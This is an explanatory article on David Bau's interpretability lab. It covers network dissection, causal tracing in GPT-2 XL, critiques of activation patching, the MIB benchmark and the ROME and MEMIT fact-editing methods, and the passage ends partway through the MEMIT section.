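# David Bau's interpretability lab at Northeastern University and its case for open access to model internals

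## What is the lab, and what does a reader need to know about the models it studies?

David Bau's lab at Northeastern University in Boston works on interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how that produces its behaviour. Bau, an assistant professor of computer science, has run the lab since he joined the university in 2022. He writes on the lab's website that it currently studies the structure of large generative models, including language models and diffusion models (a kind of image generator). The lab's best-known results concern where a language model retrieves a fact, how to change that fact by editing a small set of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The lab also runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service for experiments on very large models,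 and argues that outside researchers need access to the internals of such models.

Bau came to research after two decades in the software industry. His curriculum vitae lists Microsoft from 1993 to 2000, where he worked on Internet Explorer, then BEA Systems, then Google. At Google he created the chat service Google Talk and later led engineering teams on Image Search. He left in 2015 for a PhD at MIT under the computer vision researcher Antonio Torralba, finished his thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, in 2021, and spent 2021-22 as a postdoc in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard. The lab's editing methods apply linear algebra, a subject on which Bau had earlier written a textbook, *Numerical Linear Algebra*, with Lloyd Trefethen, his adviser at Cornell in the 1990s.

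Part of the lab's most famous work predates the lab. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the first fact-editing paper, by Meng, Bau and colleagues, appeared in February 2022, the year Bau moved from Harvard to Northeastern. Bau was the only author who listed a Northeastern affiliation. Kevin Meng, an undergraduate whom Bau supervised, and Alex Andonian were at MIT, and Yonatan Belinkov was at the Technion in Israel. Bau's main collaborators at Northeastern include Byron Wallace, who co-wrote the lab's work on learning from examples, and Arjun Guha, Jonathan Bell and Carla Brodley, who with Wallace co-wrote the paper that presents NDIF and its software.

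### How a transformer completes a sentence

A neural network is made up of many simple calculations. In a September 2025 podcast interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, Bau explained that an artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then passes on the sum if it is positive or outputs zero if it is negative. Training strengthens and weakens the connections between neurons until the network produces something useful. A large language model is a neural network trained to imitate human text, and nearly all current ones share a design called the transformer.

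A language model given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A name like "Eiffel" may take more than one token, but we'll count each word as one here, for a total of eight. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. A model with 48 layers produces 384 hidden states for these eight tokens.

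Each layer updates a hidden state by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from attention heads, components that copy information from some token positions to others. In GPT-style models, they copy only from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of "Tower" can receive information from "Eiffel" but not from "city". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a function that suppresses negative numbers, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

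After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token, "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a competent model assigns "Paris" a high probability. The word "of" alone doesn't indicate Paris, so the weights must have supplied the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at some layer and position. Attention is the only route between positions, so it must have carried the relevant information to the final token. Much of the lab's work on facts is an attempt to locate these steps.

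### Observing a value and changing it

A researcher with the weights can record all 384 vectors. Bau has called this "the luxury of looking at everything that is going on", which people who study brains do not have. A researcher could record the hidden state at "Tower", and at the last word of many other landmarks' names, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the country from the vector. If the probe works, the vector contains information about the country, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it completes the sentence.

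The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. It may detect a different feature that correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech. It may decode a property that later layers never use. And a powerful enough probe can score well by fitting noise, even if the vectors don't contain the information it is meant to find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), whose many authors include Bau, likewise classifies probes as correlational tools and calls for further tests, such as interventions, before drawing causal conclusions.

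An intervention changes an internal value while the model runs. For example, the researcher feeds in the Eiffel Tower sentence again but overwrites the hidden state at "Tower" with one recorded from a sentence about the Colosseum. The input text and the weights stay the same, so if the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the overwritten hidden state caused the change. Recording hidden states without changing them can't show this, because the input, the hidden states and the answer all vary together across ordinary sentences. A hidden state can therefore track the answer perfectly without contributing to it.

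Interventions also need careful interpretation, especially when they have no effect. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a study of how models pick up tasks from examples, a probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, yet replacing the internal state at any single position transferred the task to a new prompt 0% of the time. The paper treats this as proof that information can be present without being causally relevant. But replacing nearly all the positions together did transfer the task, and adding noise at any one example's position did no damage. So the model was using the information, which was spread over many positions. A null result at one position rules out little more than that position acting alone.

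### From labelling units to editing weights

Bau arrived at this way of working during his PhD, through research on image networks that began with pure observation. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) examined convolutional networks, whose layers pass small filters across an image. Each filter, or unit, produces a map of how strongly it responds at each place in the image. The team assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly down to the pixel. For every unit, they kept the regions with the strongest 0.5% of responses and compared them with the labelled regions for each concept. The score was the area the two shared, divided by the area they covered together. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score passed 4%.

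That is a low bar, so it matters whether people agree with the labels. For the last convolutional layer of a network trained to classify places, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels on units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people. At the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. The method also can't find a concept that is missing from the image collection.

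The team also tested whether random mixtures of units would match concepts as well as single units do. They randomly rotated the layer's 256-dimensional space, which loses no information because the next layer could undo the rotation. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. The labels therefore reflect something about how training arranges individual units. They don't show whether the rest of the network uses a unit that responds to, say, lamps.

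In *GAN Dissection* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues added a way to switch units on and off. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Observation proves even less in a generator than in a classifier, because the later layers build the picture entirely from the values at an intermediate layer, so those values must contain information about every tree in it. To find which units produce the trees, the team forced sets of units to zero or to a fixed high value, and measured how much of the picture an automatic labelling model then marked as tree. The difference between the two conditions, averaged over images and locations, is the average causal effect. Because objects usually depend on several units, the team used an optimisation procedure to find the set with the largest effect, with a penalty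 to keep the set small.

In a model that generates images of conference rooms, zeroing 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, and zeroing other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs only shrank when their units were zeroed. The researchers guessed that chairs are so essential to a conference room that the model never learned what to draw in their place. Forcing "door" units on added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited the wall, but never to the sky or a tree, so later layers can cancel an earlier change. Zeroing 20 units that people had linked to visual glitches improved a standard realism score from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17.

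The same test works on classifiers, where it resolves a question the 2017 study left open. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from the last convolutional layer of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

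| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units only slightly reduced accuracy over all scenes, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held on average across the 365 classes. This is good evidence that the network relies on these units for this job, and labelling the units could not have provided it.

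Switching a unit off is still crude, since it affects everything the unit takes part in. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead changed a generator's weights to try to alter one rule and leave the others alone. They treated the weight matrix of a single layer as an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The matrix stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value, and multiplying it by a key returns the matching value. In their generator of church pictures, a key is the vector at one location, which tends to be similar wherever the same kind of thing appears, such as the top of a dome. The value is a pattern that later layers render as a shape.

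A toy case shows why such a memory is editable. Let the key for "dome" be (1, 0) and the key for "window" be (0, 1). The matrix that stores both pairs simply has the dome's value as its first column and the window's value as its second. Overwrite the first column and every dome changes, while the windows stay as they were. Real keys overlap, so an edit for one of them spills over onto others. To limit the damage, the team looked for the new matrix that returns the new value *v* for the chosen key *k* exactly and otherwise keeps the squared error on all the stored pairs as small as possible. The solution is

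W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here W is the old matrix and C summarises how the stored keys are distributed. The team could compute C once and reuse it. Multiplying *k* by the inverse of C steers the edit away from directions that other keys use heavily. The vector Λ sets the size of the change in each row so that the edited matrix maps the new key to its new value. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, so this is a rank-one update, about the smallest structured change to a matrix. A real layer contains further nonlinear steps, so the team used this formula to fix the direction and found Λ by numerical optimisation.

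A user copied a shape from one generated picture, pasted it into another, and marked a few similar places where the new rule should apply. The edit took about eight seconds on one graphics card. When the team replaced domes with spires, the method correctly changed 92% of dome pixels, against 41% for ordinary retraining of all the weights, and it disturbed the rest of the picture far less. Replacing domes with trees was harder, with 49% for the method and 10% for retraining. For an edit that made faces smile, the method was slightly less effective than retraining but changed the rest of the face less.

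One experiment compared the rank-one weight edit with zeroing units. Some of the churches the model generated had fake watermarks, which it had learned from stock photographs. In 1,000 pictures, the original model produced 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing 30 text-related units left 6 at the bottom; zeroing 60 left 4 and began to distort the buildings. The weight edit left none and changed little else. The rotation test had found that individual units are meaningful, but zeroing them was the wrong way to remove this rule.

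The 2020 paper ends by suggesting that people would want to rewrite language models such as GPT-3 in the same way. Before that happened, *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), which Bau co-authored, used the method to make an image classifier treat wooden wheels as ordinary ones, based on a few example images. Meng and colleagues then applied the method to the last matrix in a GPT model's MLP layer, where the arithmetic is simpler and an exact formula replaces the numerical search for Λ. They named the result Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

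## How does causal tracing find where a model recalls a fact?

ROME changes one matrix in one layer. GPT-2 XL, the main model in the 2022 paper, has 48 layers, so Meng and colleagues first needed evidence about where the model retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject of a sentence, then restores one hidden state at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer.

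### Three runs of one sentence

In the first, clean run, the researcher feeds the model "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records all 384 hidden states and the probability it gives to "Paris".

In the second run, the researcher corrupts the subject by adding random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel" and "Tower" before the first layer. The other six vectors start out intact. Attention then carries the damage to later positions, and the probability of "Paris" falls.

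The third run starts from the same noisy vectors. The researcher replaces the hidden state at one position and layer with the one from the clean run, and the model computes everything after that normally. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that one vector contained information that later layers could use to get the answer, despite the damage elsewhere. Repeating this run for every position and layer gives a map of 384 scores.

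The scores come from two subtractions:

total effect = P(answer) in the clean run − P(answer) in the corrupted run

indirect effect = P(answer) with one state restored − P(answer) in the corrupted run

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after one state is restored. The total effect is 0.55 and the indirect effect of the restored state is 0.30, so restoring one vector recovers a little over half of the probability lost to the noise. The indirect effects of all the states needn't add up to the total effect, because each layer only adds to the hidden state, and restoring the state before or after a layer may recover much of the same information. Averaging over many sentences gives the average total effect and, for each position and layer, the average indirect effect.

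### What the map of GPT-2 XL looked like

The team traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They repeated each trace with ten random draws of noise, which had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings (the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer). The right token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs. The paper reports an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

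High indirect effects appeared at two sites. The late site, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, was expected because the model's prediction comes from there. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, "Tower" in our example. Because these models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, this is the first position with access to the whole name.

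To measure what MLP layers and attention each contribute, the team restored their outputs separately instead of whole hidden states. Restoring the output from a single layer did almost nothing, so the team restored the outputs from ten adjacent layers at a time.

| What the team restored | Position and layers | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Subject's last token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
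| Ten MLP outputs | Subject's last token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Subject's last token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Prompt's last token, around layer 32 | about 8.0 |

The last figure is the restored probability in the paper's appendix, 16.5%, minus the corrupted probability. The appendix matches the first row less closely. It gives a restored probability of 15.0% for the hidden state at layer 15, which implies an effect of about 6.5 points. By either figure, restoring one vector recovers at least a third of the total effect.

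A hidden state at "Tower" might already contain the fact, or it might only identify the subject, leaving later MLP layers to supply the fact. To test this, the team severed the MLP path. They recorded the MLP layers' outputs at that position in the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean hidden state as before, but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values, so the restored state could take effect only by other routes.

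With the path severed, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one in the higher layers helped about as much as before. This is consistent with the middle layers adding facts about the subject to a vector that already identifies it. The frozen outputs might themselves cause some of the loss, because they add values computed from noise to a clean vector, and a state restored early passes through more of the frozen layers. As a control, the team froze the attention outputs in the same way and saw no similar change, which partly addresses this concern.

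Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output memorised properties of it. In their account, these outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which would make it reasonable to edit only one, as ROME does.

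Traces of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) showed a similar pattern, although early attention at the subject's last token mattered more in these models. Individual sentences can differ from the average. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive states were at "Windows", not "Player". When it predicted where Madame de Montesson died, it seemed to rely mainly on "Madame", so it may have been guessing from a French title without recalling anything about her.

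### The general method behind it

Causal tracing is a form of causal mediation analysis, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in 2001. A mediator is anything through which a cause affects an outcome. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is the mediator, and the indirect effect is the part of the benefit that comes through it. In a language model, the input is the cause, the output is the outcome, and every internal value in between is a possible mediator.

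*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), the lab's survey of the field, uses this framework to organise research on model internals. It traces the approach's popularity to a 2020 study by Jesse Vig and colleagues, who measured the indirect effects of individual neurons and attention heads. In the survey's general definition, the researcher picks a mediator, a replacement value and an output measure, then compares the measure with and without the replacement. Most studies take the replacement from a different input or use a constant. Causal tracing does the opposite, starting with a damaged model and restoring clean values.

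The choice of mediator limits what a study can find. A model has few enough whole layers and MLP outputs that researchers can test every one, but each contains many kinds of information. Neurons and attention heads are finer units, but a single one often has several unrelated functions. A direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, can match a single concept more closely, but there are infinitely many directions, so researchers need an optimisation procedure to find useful ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend causal tracing for locating a behaviour, and finer units for explaining how the model produces it. A large indirect effect at "Tower" shows that the vector there matters, but not which part of it encodes Paris, or how.

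### How much depends on the noise and the measure

Activation patching means overwriting a model's internal values with values from another run, and causal tracing is the version that uses noise. Researchers must choose how to damage the input and how to score the recovery. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much these choices affect the resulting map.

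Their main alternative to noise was to replace the subject with a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They built 145 pairs of prompts from the 2022 paper's data and restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. With noise, they found the same clear peak around layer 16, but it almost disappeared when they replaced the subject instead. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

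One possible reason is that noise puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, which may disrupt more than its memory of the subject. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in a different task, where GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On ordinary sentences, the attention heads that copy the right name placed 0.58 of their attention on it on average. After the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When they instead replaced that "John" with "Mary", the heads kept their usual pattern but favored "John". Restoring a group of upstream heads recovered the model's full preference for the right name after this swap, but only about half of it after noise.

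The two kinds of corruption also test different things. When the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, the prompt still names a famous European landmark, so a restored state can only help if it distinguishes Paris from Rome. Noise destroys the general information too, so a restored state might raise the probability of "Paris" partly by indicating that the subject is a landmark. Mueller and colleagues make the related point in their survey that matched inputs find the components that respond to one specific contrast but miss others that matter to the task, while noise finds components with any effect at all. So the lower peak doesn't prove that the early site is an artefact, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it is. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak.

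Meng and colleagues also tested other kinds of noise, including noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings. The effects shrank but were still large enough to trace. The maps were substantially the same when they also corrupted the token after the subject. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one noise setting, but they don't resolve the objection, because none of them puts a real alternative subject in the prompt.

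The results also depend on how recovery is measured. The 2022 paper used the probability of the right answer, while Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Probability can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% after corruption, one restoration adds 1 to its logit, and another adds 3, with all other logits unchanged. The probability rises by about 1.7 points in the first case and 16 in the second, so the second effect is three times as large in logits but more than nine times as large in probability.

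This affects the claim that the subject's *last* token is special. Zhang and Nanda summed, over all layers, the effects of restoring MLP outputs, then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token of the subject's name shows only a slightly larger effect than the other subject tokens when the subject is replaced and the effect is measured by logit difference. With noise and the same measure, it falls behind. The evidence that MLP layers are important somewhere within the subject's name is stronger than the evidence that they are important mainly at its last token.

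Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. In the John and Mary task, replacing the name left the right answer with an average probability of 0.03, so no component could lower that average by more than 0.03. The probability measure missed one of two attention heads known to hurt performance, while the logit difference detected both.

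### Windows and backups

A separate problem is that restoring several layers at once can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers at the subject's last token, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring those layers together. With the original noise and probability measure, restoring them together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that the layers may do something together that none can do alone, or that the restored block may keep corrupted information from entering between its layers, in which case part of the peak comes from the procedure itself.

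This weakens the claim that the MLP effect is sharply localised, but the evidence for the early site remains, because the 8.7-point figure and the severing test both came from restoring hidden states one at a time. Meng and colleagues concluded from the tiny single-layer effects that information builds up across layers. The ten-layer results support a claim about a range of MLP layers, but they can't identify one layer as the fact's location.

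Backup components can hide causes altogether. In an earlier version of the survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) discuss findings that when researchers disable one attention head, others may perform its function. For example, head A might normally supply the answer, while head B does so only if A fails. Disabling A then changes little because B replaces it, and disabling B changes nothing because A still works. A researcher who disables heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

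Causal tracing partly avoids this problem because it adds a working part to a damaged model, so restoring A's clean output would bring back the answer. But if the model needs two components at once, restoring either alone may do nothing, and both will look unimportant. Restoring components in a damaged model and also disabling them in a working one would help distinguish these cases. Testing groups of components would help too, but the number of possible groups grows too fast to try them all.

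### Present practice and the MIB benchmark

Zhang and Nanda recommend using matched replacements, and noise only when no replacement has the right number of tokens. They also recommend using the logit difference, trying single layers before groups, and varying which tokens to corrupt. In the John and Mary task, corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name-copying heads, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

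*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also relies on matched inputs. Bau and three others at Northeastern co-wrote it. The benchmark has four tasks: completing sentences like the John and Mary example, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (where the question contains the answer), and answering grade-school science questions from an existing test called ARC. The main models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B (8 billion parameters). MIB tests the family of methods that includes causal tracing, but it doesn't retest the 2022 finding, because none of its tasks involves stating a property of a named subject.

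The benchmark's first track is about circuits, the subsets of components and connections that carry out a task. To score a circuit, the team replaces everything outside it with values from a matched input that should push the model towards a different answer. They then calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 7/8. The team measures this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One overall score is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

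Researchers can find a circuit by patching each connection separately and keeping those with the largest indirect effects. Because this is slow, they have developed approximations that use gradients to estimate how the output would respond to small changes in internal values. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages several such estimates at points between the two inputs, performed best overall.

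| Method | Name completion, GPT-2 Small | Name completion, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The approximation's large lead over the exact calculation is surprising, and it also appeared in a small model that the team had trained to use a known circuit. On a scale where 1 means ranking all the true connections above the others, exact patching scored 0.28, EAP-IG 0.71 and random rankings 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because its long running time forced them to use fewer examples. They add that it measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together. EAP-IG shares that second limitation, so that limitation can't fully explain the gap. Causal tracing also measures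 the effects of single states, so its map is a good guide to where to look but doesn't fully show how the states work together.

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find a specific concept inside a hidden state. For example, a model might compute 17 + 25 by carrying a one. The researcher takes the part of the hidden state that supposedly represents the carry and replaces it with the same part from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the researcher has found the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

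The best method overall was distributed alignment search, which learns directions from examples of what each swap should do. On the carry test in Llama-3.1 8B, it produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on average across layers and 65% at the best layer. Selecting individual neurons gave 47% on average and 58% at the best layer. Sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. This popular method learns to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few features, without using information about which concept to find.

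*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported further progress in a competition built on MIB. Combining several methods improved the circuits, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Methods that could learn nonlinear features did much better at finding concepts. Higher scores for finding concepts are harder to interpret, though. As Mueller and colleagues warn in their survey, a trained search method can learn the task itself instead of finding what the language model has learned, and more flexible methods have more room to do so.

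## How can one fact be changed in a model's weights?

Causal tracing had led Meng and colleagues to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject's name. Their method, ROME, can edit one of those layers so that the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". It needs a vector that identifies the tower at that layer, a vector that leads the later layers to "Rome", and a way to connect the two without disturbing the other associations stored in the layer's weight matrix.

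### A matrix as a memory

ROME edits the second of the MLP layer's two matrices, W, and treats it as an associative memory, as Bau's team had done with a layer of an image generator. The key that enters W represents the subject, and the value that comes out carries the information the model has stored about it. All the key-value pairs share the same numbers in W, so it returns each value only approximately.

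The formula for the edit assumes that training has already made W the best such compromise. Write the stored keys as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V. If W minimises the total squared difference between WK and V, it satisfies

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

Minimising the same total for the edited matrix W′, with the constraint that it return the new value v for the chosen key k, introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

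W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes VKᵀ, which is convenient because nobody has a list of the values a model memorised in training. This leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and the requirement that W′k = v determines Λ. The result is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The factor v − Wk is the difference between the output we want for k and the output W gives now. For any key q, the edit adds this difference to the output, multiplied by the fraction (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). The fraction is 1 for k itself and ideally 0 for the key of every other subject.

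A two-dimensional example shows why changing the output for one key usually changes it for others too. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W returns every key unchanged. Let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk is (−1, 1), and W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). W′ maps k to v, as intended, and still maps (0, 1) to itself. But it maps the key (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). The dot product of this key with k is 0.6, so its output shifts by 60% of v − Wk.

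The edit uses C, the second-moment matrix of the ordinary keys, to limit this spillover. C records how often and how strongly those keys point in each direction. Suppose the layer's ordinary keys are (1, 0) once, (0, 1) once and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. Computing C from these eleven keys changes the edit as follows.

| Key | Output before the edit | After, with C as the identity | After, with C from the eleven keys |
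|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the one to edit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), common | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |

The common key now barely moves, but the rare one does. The total squared error over the ten keys we didn't mean to edit falls from 6.48 to 0.96, partly because the edit shifts change onto directions that ordinary text seldom uses. For the real model, GPT-2 XL, the team estimated C once from 100,000 keys that they recorded while it processed Wikipedia articles. They included every token, not only the names of subjects, so the estimate protects typical text but gives no special protection to facts about the Louvre when someone edits a fact about the Eiffel Tower.

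### Finding the key and the value

To find k, the researcher runs the model on texts that end with the subject's name and records the vector that enters W at the name's last token. This vector varies with the words before the name, so ROME averages it over random openings. The team's implementation used 20 openings of five or ten tokens. Using no openings lowered ROME's overall score on the team's main test from 89.2 to 86.1, while adding more or longer ones made almost no difference.

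To find v, the researcher freezes all the weights, replaces W's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector, and measures how probable "Rome" becomes at the end of the sentence. Gradient descent then adjusts the trial vector for up to 20 steps to raise that probability, again with random openings in front of the sentence.

In this sentence, the model forms the key before it processes "is in the city of". Questions about the tower's architect or height would produce much the same key and so retrieve the same new value. The value must therefore carry the new city while preserving the rest of what the model knows about the tower. The search directly protects that other knowledge only by penalising any change in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a".

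Once k and v are known, the formula gives the new matrix. The team edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the MLP effect in their causal traces. A complete edit took about two seconds on one graphics card.

### What CounterFact measures

The team first tried ROME on zsRE, an existing set of factual questions. ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time, but plain fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) did so 99.6% of the time. The test for side effects, which used a randomly chosen unrelated fact, was even less informative, since accuracy stayed between about 23% and 25% for every method. Damage from an edit is more likely to appear in facts about similar subjects, as the toy example suggests.

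Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. In one record, the edit moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record has two rewordings of the statement and ten prompts about other organisations that really are in Ankara, such as the news channel TRT Haber. It also has prompts for longer text, such as one about the restaurants around the university's headquarters. The three main measures are:

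- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the true one on the original prompt.
- Generalisation is the same share on the reworded prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the true answer is still more probable than the inserted one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is low if any of them is low. The unedited model doesn't score 0, 0 and 100, because it doesn't know every fact and sometimes already prefers the false answer.

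The team compared ROME with several other methods on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. One was fine-tuning, which changed the same kind of matrix as ROME in one layer. A constrained version of fine-tuning also limited how much each weight could change. Another method, MEND, uses a second network trained to predict weight changes.

| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | Score |
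|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
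| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Almost every method could make the model repeat the new statement, though Knowledge Neurons, which edits a few neurons that seem to hold a fact, reached an efficacy of only 28.7%. It was harder to make the change hold under rewording without affecting neighbouring subjects, and only ROME did both. Training MEND on CounterFact raised its generalisation on GPT-2 XL to 97.0% but lowered its specificity to 5.5%.

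These measures are lenient because they compare only two answers. An edit can count as a success even if a third answer is the most probable, and the measures miss damage that lowers both answers' probabilities equally. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one by an average margin of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 on the rewordings.

Longer generated texts show effects of an edit that the scores don't measure. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, it put Loch Lomond nearby. But when the team changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model once described the game as a standard for Microsoft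 Office, which the team called "essence drift". Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and constrained fine-tuning on 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

An edit also works in only one direction. Editing a model to make the Space Needle the landmark of another city doesn't change its output when it is asked for that city's landmark. That would take a second edit. When the model elaborates on a new fact, it generates plausible details unsupported by evidence. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and explicitly not as a practical way to update a large model.

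### Ten thousand facts at once

Repeating ROME for each new fact worked well on GPT-J for up to ten facts, but performance was already deteriorating at 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presented MEMIT, which computes all the edits together and spreads them across several layers.

MEMIT starts from the same view of W as a memory but drops the demand that each new key return exactly its new value. It minimises the total squared error over the old and new pairs together. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the new values as the columns of M₁, the change to the matrix is

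Δ = (M₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average second-moment matrix of ordinary keys, multiplied by a number λ. A constant multiplying C cancels out of ROME's formula, but in MEMIT λ sets the weight of the old memories relative to the new ones, roughly as if λ were the number of old keys. The team set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J. Raising it preserved more of the original behaviour but made the new facts less reliable.

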